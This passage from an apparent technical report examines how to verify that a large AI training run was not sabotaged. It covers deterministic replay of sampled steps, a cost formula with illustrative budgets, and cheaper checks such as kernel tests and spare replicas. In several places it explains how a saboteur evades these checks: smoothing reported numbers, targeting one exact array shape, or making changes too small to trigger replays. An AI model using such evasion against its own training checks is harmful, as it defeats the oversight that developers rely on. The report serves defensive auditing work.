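The scores reduced the time by 49% and 67% for the changed learning rates but increased it by 38% for the skipped updates. Choosing the number of draws also required knowing which steps were altered, and a real auditor would not know this. A careful saboteur can defeat the scores by reporting ordinary-looking numbers. When Xia and colleagues smoothed the reports for five altered steps in a 200-step run, the auditor needed 92 draws with the scores and 74 without them. Purely random draws are the safer assumption against a saboteur who plans ahead.

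#### What it assumes about the hardware

ReplayAudit requires the replay to use the same type of accelerator and the same software as the training. Under those conditions, Xia and colleagues reproduced bit for bit all 2,100 steps they tested, on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. A customer who obtains the software independently could expose a library that only the trainer had altered.

Deterministic kernels made the seven-billion-parameter model's training steps 13% longer with texts of 512 tokens and 50% longer with texts of 2,048. Hashing and record-keeping added less than 1%, but LoRA trains so few weights that a checkpoint was only about 61 megabytes. At 12 bytes per weight, a checkpoint for training all seven billion weights would take about 84 gigabytes, nearly 1,400 times as much. The low overhead of hashing and frequent checkpoints therefore does not carry over to pre-training.

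### A cost formula

The extra cost of checking a run, as a share of what the run would cost without checks, is

s + r × c + h + e

- s is the slowdown of the main run.
- r is the number of replayed steps divided by the number of steps in the run.
- c is the cost of a replayed step relative to an ordinary one.
- h is the cost of storage and hashing.
- e is the cost of the engineers' time.

Slowing down the main run adds much more compute than using a slow reference, because the reference runs only on the sampled steps. With r at 3%, a reference that needs five times as much compute per step adds 15%, while a main run that takes five times as long adds 400%. Open-1B, which uses arithmetic that works on any chip, has roughly this slowdown in its main run.

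The slowdown is also the hardest term to predict. In the examples from earlier sections, Unimatch's steps took about as long as ordinary ones, Megatron's deterministic mode was about 2% slower, and one attention kernel's backward pass slowed by more than a third.

### Two illustrative budgets

Both budgets below are illustrations with assumed prices. They cover the 70-billion-parameter run from the table above, which costs $100 a step, or $10 million in total. Deterministic steps cost 10% more than ordinary ones. Storage costs $20 per terabyte per month for three months, hashing every step adds 1%, and engineers' time costs $400,000. The developer draws 299 steps in both budgets.

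With determinism always on, the developer saves a checkpoint every 20 steps and replays each sampled step on a trusted stack that rounds the same way, such as one with libraries built from reviewed source code. The hashes from the replay must match the recorded ones.

When only the replays are deterministic, the main run uses its ordinary fast kernels. For each drawn step, the developer loads the nearest earlier checkpoint and runs one step with the drawn step's batch on both the suspect stack and the trusted one. Reconstructing the exact state before the drawn step would be pointless because the developer cannot match the main run's bits. A checkpoint every 1,000 steps is enough.

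| Item | Determinism always on | Determinism only in replays |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown of the main run | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Replays | $345,000 | $66,000 |
| Storage | $252,000 | $5,000 |
| Hashing | $100,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Engineering | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| **Total** | **About $2.1 million (21%)** | **About $0.47 million (5%)** |

Saving a checkpoint every 20 steps balances storage costs against replay costs. Saving one every 100 steps would cut storage costs by about $200,000 but add $1.3 million in replays. The replays amount to 3.1% of the steps, which is a modest expense by the standards of large developers. Google reports that about 4.5% of the computed steps in its Gemini 2.5 run were replays or rollbacks for debugging.

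The first total depends mostly on the slowdown, ranging from about $1.3 million at 2% to $6.2 million at 50%. The 1% for hashing is optimistic for a model this large. Hashing took 21% of the step time in Open-1B, and at that rate it would be the largest item in the table. A developer facing that much overhead could hash only the checkpoints and replay each drawn interval to its end, which would nearly double the cost of the replays.

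#### What the cheaper budget loses

The smaller compute budget tests the stack on real weights and data, but it cannot confirm what the main run did. If someone edited a checkpoint, or one machine returned wrong results for an hour, both replays would start from the damaged weights and agree with each other. The recorded hashes do not help, because the replays never match the main run bit for bit.

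The replays also miss an alteration in any fast kernel that deterministic mode switches off.

The developer can still replay from one checkpoint to the next and accept any result within a set tolerance. Nguyen and colleagues set theirs at ten times the largest error in honest replays. For a network whose GPU operations were not repeatable, the accepted error ranged from 5% to 84% of the distance the weights moved during a segment. At the upper end, a segment could pass even if most of its movement was wrong. The checker also had to train a full reference model to set the tolerance. Partly for this reason, verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining.

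### Cheaper partial measures

The cheapest check is to compare each new kernel build's results with a trusted higher-precision calculation before a run. This would reveal a kernel that always multiplies its results by 1.001. Testing 500 combinations of kernel and array shape for ten minutes each takes about 83 GPU-hours, or $250 at $3 an hour. Even with several weeks of an engineer's time, the total cost is a small fraction of either budget.

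Such a test covers only the inputs and shapes that the developer tries. Wang (2026) notes in *SCOUT* that an error may appear at one input shape and not another. SCOUT, a tool for locating faults during training, groups shapes that make a kernel follow the same internal path and tests one from each group. This suits accidental faults, but an attacker can write code that acts on one exact shape. A test before the run also cannot detect a file that someone replaces afterwards. The developer can catch most such replacements by checking from outside the suspect stack, each time training starts, that the file's hash matches the tested version.

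During the run, SCOUT repeats one layer's work between training steps, using identical inputs on GPUs that hold equivalent copies of the model, and looks for a GPU whose result differs. Only the repeated work has to be deterministic. Wang estimates that this adds 0.3% to the compute for a 50-layer model when the check runs every 20 steps with three versions of the input. Like ByteDance's vote among machines, SCOUT cannot detect an altered library that every GPU loads.

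Ma and colleagues suggest adding one spare copy of the model that repeats a different copy's work at each step and compares the gradients. They propose this for detecting hardware faults, because they found that checksums built into matrix multiplication missed some of them. In a run with 128 copies, the spare would add about 0.8% to the compute. If one copy always returned wrong gradients and the spare picked a copy at random each step, it would have a 95% chance of checking the faulty copy within 382 steps. A developer could install a trusted stack on the spare, so that each comparison also tested the libraries the other copies share. The comparison would need a tolerance unless the two stacks rounded identically. It would not cover the optimizer or the sums across copies.

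Replaying a step only when a measurement looks wrong takes even less compute. Google's system did this and repeated about one step in 400. But this method catches only faults that the measurements reveal, and the detector in *TrainSDC* missed many of the smaller ones. A saboteur can choose a change small enough to avoid triggering a replay.
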